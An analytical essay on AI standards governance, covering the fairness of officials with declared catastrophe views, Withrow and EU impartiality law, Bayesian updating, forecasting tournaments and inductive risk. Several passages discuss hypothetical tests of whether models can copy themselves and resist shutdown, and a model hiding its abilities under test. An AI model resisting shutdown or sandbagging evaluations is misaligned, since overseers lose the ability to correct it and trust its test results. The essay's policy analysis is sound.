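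The usual reply is that voluntary standards do not coerce anybody. The FTC's proposed ban would have made certain advertisements to children illegal, whereas a developer who finds a standard alarmist, or a user who finds it complacent, can ignore it or follow a competing one. On this argument, the freedom to refuse a standard substitutes for public comment and judicial review, because few will follow a standard that reflects only its author's obsessions.

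That is reasonable for a payment protocol, but less so for a document that a government can turn into a condition of doing business. Governments often do this through contracts. The US Defense Department, for example, requires contractors who handle certain sensitive but unclassified information to follow NIST's security requirements. NIST does not enforce them, but a company that wants those contracts has little choice but to follow them.

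A statute can have a similar effect. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a defence to some companies that discover their own violations, if they substantially comply with the most recent version of NIST's risk framework for generative AI. By revising the framework, NIST can change what a company must do to qualify, without a new vote in the Texas legislature. California's law on frontier models requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they incorporate national and international standards into it, and comply with it. A developer that includes a voluntary standard in its framework may therefore be legally required to follow that standard.

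The June restrictions showed that governments can also apply pressure more directly. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The R Street Institute pointed out that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models. In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

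Lutnick also combined voluntary commitments with a threat when he lifted the controls. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments.

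Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before the release, so the episode is not an example of punishment for ignoring a voluntary standard. But Kessler's answer connected the two, and a developer that heard it would be unwise to treat the next voluntary testing standard as optional.

The reply about coercion therefore holds only for standards that companies can refuse in practice. Standards writers cannot always predict which documents will later become binding, and treating every technical note as a draft law would make NIST's work very slow. The body that makes a standard compulsory should invite comments at that point. American agencies normally do this when they write an outside standard into a regulation, but a private letter to one company involves no request for comments.

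Standard setters have more responsibility when they already know that a law or contract depends on their work. In that case, they should provide some substitute for public comment and court review before claiming a rulemaker's freedom to hold strong opinions.

### When one body writes the standard and judges compliance

Some organisations do both kinds of work. The leading American case on combined functions is *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), in which a Wisconsin medical board investigated allegations that a doctor who performed abortions had, among other things, practised under another name and split fees. The board then planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence, but a lower court stopped it because the board would have judged the results of its own investigation.

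The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Byron White wrote that anyone who objects to such a combination must overcome a "presumption of honesty and integrity in those serving as adjudicators" and show that the risk of actual bias is too high to tolerate. He compared the board to judges, who may decide that there is enough evidence to arrest someone and later preside over the trial. He accepted that the facts of a particular case could make the risk intolerable, as in earlier cases where the adjudicator had a financial stake in the outcome or had been personally abused by a party.

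Federal law gives companies more protection than *Withrow* requires. In a formal adjudication, agency staff who investigate or prosecute a case may not help decide it, although the agency's heads may be involved in both. Congress exempted export controls from this rule and from other protections.

The medical board in *Withrow* had investigated the doctor, but it had not written the standard it applied to him. Officials who write a standard and then judge compliance with it face a different temptation. Suppose a scientist designs a test for loss of human control, and a company later fails it and argues that it measures the wrong thing. If she also decides whether the company complied, she must judge a criticism of her own work. Her general opinion of AI risk was acceptable while she was designing the test, because colleagues and critics could still change the test. It is more dangerous when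 she is judging compliance, if she treats every objection as an attempt to evade a rule she thinks vital. *Withrow* suggests that holding both roles would not by itself disqualify her, but it would be wise to have somebody else decide the case.

The EU AI Office faces this problem now. The AI Act gives it the job of encouraging codes of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts led the drafting of the first code, published in July 2025, but the AI Office organised the process, and the Commission then assessed the code as adequate. Signing is voluntary, and Meta publicly refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets its legal duties.

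Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce those duties, largely through the AI Office. It can demand information from a company, evaluate its models and require it to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, which oversaw the writing of the code, may therefore also have to decide whether Meta's alternative is good enough.

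Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies to such a decision, gives every person the right to have their affairs handled "impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time" by EU institutions. It also entitles them to a hearing before an individual measure that would harm them, access to their file and reasons for the decision. The rules on AI models let the Commission act first in an emergency, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible. Anthropic asked for something similar in June when it called for a process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

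The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the duty of impartiality to require both that officials not be personally biased and that their institution offer enough guarantees to exclude legitimate doubt about bias. In *August Wolff v. Commission* (2019), a German company was in litigation with Germany's medicines regulator over a hormone cream. An EU scientific committee chose an employee of that regulator to lead its review of the same kind of product. The Court annulled the resulting restrictions for the companies that had sued, although nobody had proved that the employee was biased. In such a case EU law is stricter than *Withrow*, because legitimate doubt about impartiality can be enough to annul a decision.

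This suggests a fairly clear division of work within the AI Office. An official who has said that AI could escape human control can help prepare guidance for all developers. She can probably also take part in enforcement, because the code already lists loss of control among the risks companies must assess, and her opinion does not concern any particular company. But if she had negotiated with Meta over the code and publicly attacked the company for refusing to sign, the Office should give Meta's file to someone else. An official who thought loss of control was a fantasy would have a different difficulty in enforcement, because he would have to apply the law as written, even to a risk he would have left out.

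## How to tell a strong prior view from a closed mind

Courts applying the closed-mind test must judge a rulemaker mostly by what he has said or written. Probability theory describes more exactly how an open mind responds to evidence, and researchers have tested whether people who disagree about AI respond that way.

### Bayes' rule

Someone who says there is a 20 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe has expressed a prior view as a probability. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, states how far new evidence should move that number. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which divide the chance that something is true by the chance that it is not. A probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

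odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not real. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the danger is real, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose two officials work at a testing institute. An alarmed official puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent, and a sceptic puts it at 0.1 percent. A test produces a result that both consider ten times as likely if the danger is real. The alarmed official's odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5, which is a probability of 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 71 percent. The sceptic's odds rise from 1 in 999 to 10 in 999, or about 1 percent. The table continues the example with further results of equal strength.

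| Evidence so far | Alarmed official | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.1% |
| One result | about 71% | about 1% |
| Two independent results | about 96% | about 9% |
| Three independent results | above 99% | about 50% |

Both officials have treated the evidence in the same way, multiplying their odds by ten after each result. Yet the gap between their percentages grows from about 20 points to 70 after one result and 87 after two, and narrows only with the third. The sceptic has raised his estimate about ninetyfold after two results, but anyone watching the percentages might conclude that he was ignoring the tests.

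Reassuring evidence lowers both estimates in the same way. A result ten times as likely if there is no danger as if there is would take the alarmed official from 20 percent to about 2.4 percent, and the sceptic from 0.1 percent to about 0.01 percent. The calculation assumes the results are independent. If a second test repeats the faulty method of an earlier one, multiplying by ten again counts the same evidence twice.

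Evidence cannot move an official who puts the risk at exactly 0 percent, because odds of zero multiplied by ten are still zero. The same is true of an official at exactly 100 percent. At any other number, an official's mind is closed only if she refuses to learn from the evidence. Someone at 50 percent does this if she gives every possible result a likelihood ratio of 1, so that no result would change her estimate. An official who puts the risk at one in a million may look closed-minded without being so. After two results that each multiply the odds by ten, he should be at about one in 10,000, which most people would still take to mean that he sees no risk.

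How extreme a belief is is separate from how well it responds to evidence, which psychologists can measure directly. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies of political beliefs with 6,181 participants, and defines rigidity as a failure to revise beliefs in line with evidence.

Bayes' rule also requires a person's probability today to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after a test, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. So a test can't raise her estimate under every possible outcome. For the same reason, someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently think he has more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it at 1 percent or higher.

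Two officials who begin at 20 percent and 0.1 percent can both be rational and still disagree after a long conversation. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with identical priors must agree once their current probabilities, and their rationality, are common knowledge among them, but these officials have different priors. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about acting under disagreement, reports doubts about how far Aumann's result applies in practice, particularly because it assumes identical priors.

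### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. According to a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-range questions. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, the median superforecaster put it at about 2 percent, and neither group persuaded the other much. Some critics suspected that the participants had never properly engaged with one another's arguments.

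The institute tested this suspicion in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, met eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers or researchers with a good knowledge of AI. They discussed whether, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

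The participants worked on it for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

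Even that small convergence owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to growing government and public attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60 to 30 percent partly for this reason.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement that remained:

- The groups might not have understood each other. The evidence was against this, since members of each group could summarise the other's best arguments about as its own members would have put them.
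- They might have expected different things to happen by 2030. This explained little. One of the best questions anyone found would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.
- They might have expected different things in the long run. There was substantial evidence for this. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median for a range of very bad outcomes from AI was 30 percent, not far from the concerned group's 40 percent.
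- They might have had different ideas about how the world works and what counts as good evidence. This also seemed to matter. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight.

The question that would close 5 percent of the gap was whether the evaluation group METR or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic thought this only 1 percent likely, but said such a finding would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. That increase is almost exactly what the tenfold evidence in the illustration above would produce.

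The median concerned participant thought the same finding was 25 percent likely. Yet the group's median forecast if it happened was also 25 percent, no higher than at the start of the study. Some members thought the finding would mean dangerous AI was close, while others thought it would show that evaluators were catching the danger in time. The two groups therefore disagreed about the likelihood ratio as well as the prior. Officials could likewise agree on every fact in a test report and reasonably revise their estimates by different amounts.

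Each group also trusted people like themselves. The concerned group's median would have fallen from 25 to 6 percent if three of five named safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, had halved their estimates by 2030. The median sceptic would not have moved in that case, but would have risen to 1 percent if the typical superforecaster had become much more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new, convincing evidence. That can be sensible, but it means neither group would learn much from the other's experts.

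The study is small, and the institute chose its participants because they disagreed. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the study and recommended some of the concerned participants. The institute also looked for people who would cooperate, so the participants may have been more willing to listen than most officials in a public dispute. The study also doesn't show that anybody's mind was closed. Eight weeks of discussion produced few new facts about AI, and somebody who had already considered an argument had no reason to change their mind on hearing it again.

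Scientists in other fields behave in much the same way. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with an opponent whether either of them had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, but they often came to see more precisely when it held. These are self-reports, and they may well overstate how open-minded the scholars were.

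Test results may be unable to settle some disagreements about AI. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, divides the arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Testing can supply facts and sometimes evidence about causes, but it cannot determine how many present benefits are worth giving up to avoid a small chance of disaster. An official's firm answer to that question is therefore no sign that her mind is closed to evidence.

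### When the forecasts met events

Some of the predictions from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both the experts and the superforecasters had greatly underestimated near-term AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to benchmark results that occurred. The experts had predicted that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters had predicted 2035, but AI models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

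Errors that keep going in the same direction suggest that forecasters are not using all their evidence. If they were, nobody could predict which way they would be wrong next. An official who has underestimated AI three years running should therefore raise her next forecast of what models will be able to do, even if she leaves her estimate of catastrophe alone. Errors in forecasting progress do not show that the more worried group was right about catastrophe, because faster progress is evidence of danger only to someone who thinks that capable AI is likely to be dangerous. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe was the same whether or not AI became a competent programmer by 2030.

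### How beliefs colour the reading of studies

People can apply Bayes' rule properly only if they first assess the evidence fairly. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested whether scientists do. He ran a laboratory experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and an experimental survey of practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversial issue. In both, participants judged research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs. The effect was larger among students with stronger beliefs.

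Masnick and Zimmerman found something similar in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, although their experiment was not a direct replication. They asked 94 people what they expected a study to find, then gave them a report of it. People whose expectations matched the findings rated the study's method more highly and thought its findings more important and interesting.

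People can also hold strong beliefs on very little evidence. In *The Theory-Ladenness of Data*, researchers gave one group evidence that dinosaurs were cold-blooded and another group evidence that they were warm-blooded. Each group then reported a strong belief in the theory it had read about. A scientist who has spent years on catastrophic risk has much better grounds for her opinion than these readers had, but the strength of her belief is not a good measure of those grounds.

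The bias Koehler found is easy to overstate, because some unequal treatment of evidence is rational. If careful and careless studies are equally common, a surprising result is more likely to come from a careless one. A physicist who hears that a particle has travelled faster than light is right to check for faulty equipment first. Similarly, an official who thinks AI catastrophe very unlikely may be right to suspect that an alarming test result comes from a flawed test.

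A sceptical official goes wrong if he uses his prior twice. Suppose tests of a certain type, including the faulty ones, produce an alarming result ten times as often when the danger is real as when it is not. If he put the probability of danger at 0.1 percent before the test, an alarming result should move him to about 1 percent. If he first reduces the ratio from ten to two because he finds the result hard to believe, he moves only to about 0.2 percent, even though his 0.1 percent already reflected that disbelief. An alarmed official makes the same mistake in reverse if she accepts a badly designed test because its result sounds right to her.

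People who read evidence in a biased way can still be persuaded. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a 2025 paper, describes earlier work on belief in conspiracy theories, which many people assume evidence cannot change. In that work, a conversation with an AI system that used evidence tailored to each person's belief reduced the belief substantially and durably. If such beliefs can change, an official's firm opinion on AI risk is weak evidence that she cannot be persuaded.

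### Evidence named in advance

To tell whether an official has an open mind, an observer can look at how she handles evidence. The most direct check is to ask her, before a test, which results would change her estimate of the risk and by roughly how much. An official with an open mind should be able to name at least one such result. Asking beforehand is better because once she knows the result, she can decide it was never very important.

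An official who says what evidence would change her mind should also say how likely she thinks that evidence is to appear. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic said that two AI attacks with large and rising death tolls by 2030 would raise the risk forecast from 0.1 to 1.3 percent, but put the chance of such attacks at only about 0.25 percent. An official who wanted to look open-minded could name equally unlikely evidence and never have to change her mind. A safety institute would also be unwise to wait for such evidence, because evidence is useful only if it is reasonably likely to appear in time to act on it.

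*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tests a method for finding better questions. Experts build a simplified network of future events, choosing those whose outcomes would be most informative about the risk. An institute could ask its own staff to do this on a smaller scale, using as events the results that its tests might produce within a year.

Honest people can still fail this check, because they are poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants in the 2023 study often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several lowered their forecasts when governments began to pay attention. Time to think also mattered. The concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe, given the rising death tolls, was 37 percent after about ten minutes of thought and 17 percent when they had about an hour to answer a later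 version of the question. An official who departs from an earlier promise may therefore have thought harder about it, and she should have a chance to explain.

### A record of revisions

An official's record of changing her mind is harder to fake than a promise to do so in future. The most convincing changes are those she made for a stated reason, around the time the evidence appeared, and in a direction she didn't welcome. It also helps if she then acted differently, for example by dropping a test she had designed or adding one she had resisted.

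Small changes in an official's risk estimate are weaker evidence of an open mind. Christiano's warning that his estimates could change from day to day shows how rough they were, but not whether he would revise them in response to a test result. An official could also make a small change every year, such as from 20 to 18 percent, to build a reputation for flexibility. A change of opinion that follows a change of minister is even weaker evidence, because the official may only want to keep her job.

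Not revising an estimate is little sign of a closed mind if the official has seen no surprising evidence. A sceptic's estimate can also rise tenfold and still round to zero, so an observer should ask for it in odds. The observer should then check whether the changes all go in the same direction. An official who raises her estimate slightly after every new model is probably reacting too slowly, because she could have foreseen most of those increases. But a short run of changes in one direction may be chance.

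### Equal scrutiny of welcome and unwelcome results

Koehler's experiments suggest also checking whether an official finds as many faults in studies whose results she likes as in those whose results she dislikes. An institute can look for this in her written reviews of past evaluations. It would do better to ask her to judge a test's design before anyone has run it, when she does not know whether she will like the result. If she approves the design but later calls the test worthless, she should be able to point to something that went wrong when it was run.

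An official can appear balanced by making many trivial criticisms of results she welcomes and one fatal criticism of each result she doesn't. Counting objections is therefore useless, and someone who understands the tests has to judge how serious each objection is. But uneven criticism isn't always a sign of bias. If most of the alarming studies in a field are weaker than the reassuring ones, or the reverse, a fair reviewer will criticise the weaker group more.

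The reviewer's critics have prior views too. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous will tend to see the evidence for danger as strong, and so to think that anyone unmoved by it has a closed mind. An institute that uses these checks should ask at least one person from each side of the dispute to apply them.

### An official who expects catastrophe

Suppose an official who puts the risk at 20 percent is about to test whether a new model can copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down. She says beforehand that she will raise her estimate if the model succeeds and lower it slightly if it fails. The model fails, and she moves to 19 percent. This is a reasonable response to one weak piece of evidence, though her critics may find the change absurdly small. The median concerned participant in 2023 would have lowered their estimate only from 25 to about 23 percent on learning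 that no such abilities had been found by the end of 2030.

It would be different if the official said the model had hidden its abilities and was therefore more dangerous than one that had openly copied itself. A model might behave differently under test, which is a good reason to treat its failure to copy itself as weak evidence. But if copying itself would have raised her estimate of the danger, failing to do so has to lower it at least a little. An official who becomes more worried whatever the model does is no longer learning about the danger from the test. Before the next test, her colleagues could ask her what a safe model would do differently from one that was hiding something, and design the test to check for it.

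### An official who dismisses it

Another official says the risk is zero. His colleagues should first ask whether he means it literally, since many people say "zero" when they mean "too small to worry about". If he says he means one in a thousand, he has the same prior as the sceptic in the illustration, and evidence can change his mind.

Now suppose the model does copy itself. The official objects that the testers gave it unusual help, and that an ability shown in a laboratory would not necessarily harm anyone outside it. One of the sceptics in 2023 raised similar points about such a finding, adding that people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards. These objections are fair, but the official should then say what kind of test would answer them and how far a positive result would change his view.

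Suppose the testers remove the unusual help, the model copies itself again, and the sceptical official raises a new objection. He may still be right, because a new test can have new faults, but after several rounds the pattern becomes harder to defend. Three independent results, each ten times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not, should have moved him from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent. If he is still at 0.1 percent, he must think the results were much weaker evidence than that or all share the same flaw, and he should be able to say which. If he cannot, he has much the same problem as the alarmed official who treats every test that finds no danger as proof of concealment, although colleagues who share his assumptions may take longer to notice it.

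## Arguments for and against letting people with declared views on catastrophe shape standards

An official who is open to evidence may still be a poor choice for standards work if companies would not trust her or if she would neglect other harms. A government may also have good reasons to appoint her that are unrelated to how readily she changes her mind. People on both sides tend not to state their premises, even though they often disagree mainly about one of them.

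### Expertise

One argument for letting people with declared views shape standards is that their expertise is needed. Designing good tests for advanced AI models takes people who have worked closely with such models, and nearly all of those people have an opinion on how dangerous the models are. A government that turns away everyone with an opinion will therefore turn away nearly everyone who can do the work.

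Recruiters' experience supports the first premise. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the government struggles to hire testers because they could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped hire staff for a Georgetown University think tank in 2019, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI than to risk hiring technical people who knew nothing about policy. Zwetsloot now runs a fellowship that places technical specialists in government, so he has some stake in the shortage, but Kratsios reported a similar problem.

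Critics can attack the second premise by pointing out that many people study catastrophic AI risk because they already fear it, as Paul Christiano did. Widespread alarm among specialists is then weak evidence that studying the field gives people reason for alarm. Some useful experts also have no public position on the risk. NIST's measurement scientists know a great deal about designing reliable tests, and few of them have published an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

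This objection weakens the authority of the specialists' opinions more than the value of their skills, since someone who has learned to test a model can do it whatever her reason for learning. People who think AI is safe also choose their careers partly for that reason, and may prefer building models to testing them. The need for specialists' skills is therefore a good reason not to exclude everyone with a declared view, but it is no reason to prefer people who are alarmed. It will also become a weaker reason as more people learn to do this work.

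### Elected governments and career scientists

Another argument for appointing people with declared views is democratic. Voters choose a government partly for its priorities, and it can't carry them out through officials who work against them. It may therefore choose officials who share its view of AI risk. The D.C. Circuit used a version of this argument to defend the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a political appointee.

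Career scientists are a harder case, because they are supposed to outlast the government that hired them. The UK Government's *The Civil Service code* (2015) sets out most clearly what a country can ask of such people. It covers the civil servants at the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. The Code defines objectivity as basing advice and decisions on "rigorous analysis of the evidence", and impartiality as acting solely on the merits of the case and serving governments of different political persuasions equally well.

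The Code forbids several things that a scientist with strong views might be tempted to do:

- She must not ignore "inconvenient facts or relevant considerations" when she gives advice.
- She must not frustrate a policy, once ministers have decided on it, by declining to act.
- She must not let her personal political views determine her advice.

Nothing on this list forbids her to believe that AI could kill most people. But she has to do the work properly if ministers tell her to focus on fraud instead of loss of control, and she has to report her test results even when they are reassuring.

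It is less clear whether an opinion on AI risk is a political view. An estimate of the likelihood of a catastrophe looks like a forecast, which should rest on evidence. An opinion on how much economic growth a country should give up to avoid the catastrophe is much closer to politics. A scientist can offer ministers the forecast as advice, but under the Code her own view on how much growth to give up should not determine what she tells them.

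The Code also limits the argument from democracy. Civil servants are hired on merit through fair and open competition, so a minister may not choose a scientist for sharing his views. Ministers who want committed allies can appoint special advisers, whom the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* allows the Code to exempt from objectivity and impartiality. According to the Institute for Government, a government can add to the Code without a vote in Parliament, but only an act of Parliament can change its minimum requirements. A minister would therefore need a new act to drop the impartiality requirement for scientists he agrees with.

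A defender of the argument might reply that a new institute needs people who believe in its purpose, because career staff who think the danger is hypothetical could neglect the work without disobeying anyone. That worry is fair for an institute's first year, but the US institute's mandate changed within nineteen months of its founding. If Christiano's post had required agreement with the government, he should have left with the Biden administration, and the institute would have lost one of its most experienced testers. He stayed to work under a government with different priorities, which is what the British Code requires of civil servants, though it does not bind him. Only his colleagues could judge whether he served both governments equally well.

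### Whether a low estimate is the neutral one

Defenders of people like Christiano also point out that choosing not to test for loss of control makes sense only if the danger is very small, impossible to measure or less urgent than others. An institute's leaders therefore act on an estimate of the danger whether or not they test for it, and a rule that excluded only people with high estimates would favour those with low ones.

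Sceptics can answer that the burden of proof falls on those who predict an unprecedented disaster rather than on doubters, because scientists normally assume that an effect is absent until someone demonstrates it. But this convention is a choice about which mistakes to risk. Medicines regulators make the opposite choice by requiring companies to show that a drug is safe before selling it.

A more serious limit of the argument is that some people really are undecided. An official can be unsure how large the risk is without assuming that it is zero. The argument therefore refutes the claim that a dismissive official is neutral, but it does not show that every candidate is equally committed to a view.

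### Inductive risk

The choice between burdens of proof is an example of a general problem in science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make judgements of value as part of their scientific work, and not only when they choose what to study. His argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
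3. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Accepting or rejecting a hypothesis therefore requires a value judgement.

In Rudner's two examples from quality control, a chemist should demand strong evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison, while a manufacturer needs much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that detonating the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

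The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Its effect on an official's decision is easy to calculate. Suppose two officials agree that there is a 5 percent chance that a new model would enable a devastating attack. One of them thinks that missing a real danger would be 99 times as bad as restricting a harmless model, while the other thinks it would be four times as bad. If each wants to minimise the expected harm, the probability at which they should restrict the model is:

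threshold = cost of a needless restriction ÷ (cost of a needless restriction + cost of a missed danger)

This is 1 ÷ 100, or 1 percent, for the first official and 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent, for the second. Only the first official should restrict the model, even though they agree on how likely the danger is.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) uses laboratory studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in animals to show that the problem begins long before the final decision. Animals that receive no dioxin usually develop some cancers too, so researchers must decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both kinds of error. Douglas found that researchers make similar choices when they select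 a method, classify ambiguous data and interpret the results.

AI testers also have to make choices that the evidence alone doesn't settle. When they compare novices who plan an attack with a model's help to novices who plan one without it, they must decide how large a difference to treat as more than luck, how many attempts to allow, and whether a half-successful attack counts as a success. On each choice, an official who mainly fears missing a danger will lean the opposite way from one who mainly fears obstructing a useful product.

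Values still have a limited role in this account. Douglas agreed with Hempel that a value judgement cannot itself support a hypothesis. The severity of a catastrophe may be a reason to act on less evidence, but it does not make the catastrophe more likely. An official who raises her estimate of a catastrophe's probability because the outcome would be terrible, and also acts at a lower probability for the same reason, counts the severity twice.

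The philosophers of science Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin thought that scientists could leave it to other people to weigh the consequences of error. A scientist would report how probable a hypothesis is, and the people who use her report would decide whether that is probable enough. Jeffrey also pointed out that one finding may serve many decisions in which a mistake would do very different amounts of harm, so a scientist cannot choose a single level of proof that suits them all. This division of work is appealing in government because voters can remove the minister who weighs the consequences.

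Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of, say, 5 percent has still decided that the evidence is good enough to accept that figure. This argument is clever but does little to weaken the reply, since the scientist can report a range and say how unsure she is. Douglas gave a better answer, which is that decision-makers never see most of the choices scientists make earlier in their research and so cannot correct for them. For example, a minister who reads that a model failed to help novices may not know that the testers ignored every partial success.

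The critics' proposal works reasonably well for a test report. The tester can publish the raw results with their uncertainty and describe the doubtful cases, and a minister can then decide what to do. The proposal works less well for a standard that tells developers which models are safe enough, because such a standard needs a pass mark, and setting one requires a value judgment about the consequences of error. The standard's writers can leave that judgment to a minister or a legislature, but someone has to make it before a developer can use the standard.

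### Trust in the standards body

Critics argue that a standards body should avoid authors with declared views on catastrophe, even those who would do the work fairly. Companies can usually ignore a voluntary standard, so it works only if people who disagree about AI are willing to follow it. They will be less willing if they think its author is campaigning for a cause. This argument holds even if no scientist is free of values.

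NIST employees reportedly had this fear about Christiano, but the institute had met with distrust even before news of his appointment. In December 2023, according to VentureBeat, members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its planned research grants for the institute, complaining of a lack of transparency and that NIST had not announced a competitive process. They were mainly concerned about a possible grant to RAND, a think tank with ties to effective altruism. Effective altruism's reputation probably made the grant more controversial, but NIST could have avoided the complaint about procedure without asking what anyone at RAND believed.

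One problem with the argument is that it lets people disqualify an official by announcing that they distrust her. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes a dispute in journalism that shows how this could happen. After NBC News reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against non-profits that criticised it, OpenAI privately complained that the reporter's salary came from a fellowship partly funded by a group mentioned in the story. According to Tani, the company objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. NBC added a disclosure. OpenAI had a reasonable point about disclosure, but a company that disliked a safety test could make the same complaint about the tester and never discuss the result.

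The critics can reply that only reasonable distrust should count, which is roughly how American ethics rules treat the appearance of partiality. They would then need evidence that a declared view leads reasonable people to reject a standard. Christiano's appointment provides little such evidence, since OpenAI and Anthropic agreed four months later, in August 2024, to give the institute access to their models. But the leaders of those companies had also spoken publicly about catastrophic risk, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how a more sceptical developer would react.

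The argument for impartiality applies most strongly to the person who speaks for an institute or signs its reports, because outsiders judge the institute partly by that person. It applies less strongly to one scientist on a team whose members check one another's work.

### Displacement of present harms

Officials also influence which harms an institute measures, and a small institute can measure only a few. If officials choose the harms they think are most serious, those who fear catastrophe will choose tests for it, leaving less attention for discrimination and other harms that AI already causes. The people who suffer those harms have a strong reason to object to appointing such officials.

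*Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) gives an insider's account of this happening. Oduro works on policy at Data & Society, which researches the social effects of technology. In November 2023 she attended NIST's first workshop to set up the institute, where the proposed working groups included one on Society and Technology. She asked NIST to consider bias and discrimination in all the groups, because these problems also arise in evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses and dealing with synthetic content. NIST did not adopt her suggestion, and the Society and Technology group became a group on Safety & Security.

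Oduro is an advocate for the work that lost out, but her account is specific and she was there. It shows that an institute can set present harms aside at the start, when it draws up its list of working groups. She does not say who made the change or why, so her account does not show that officials with declared views on catastrophe were responsible. The workshop also took place months before Christiano's appointment.

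Oduro attributes later changes at the two institutes to a different cause: national security and commercial competition. In early 2025 the British institute said that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". That June the American institute received its new mandate from an administration whose vice president had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Ministers who care mainly about foreign rivals can evidently displace work on discrimination as thoroughly as scientists who fear extinction can.

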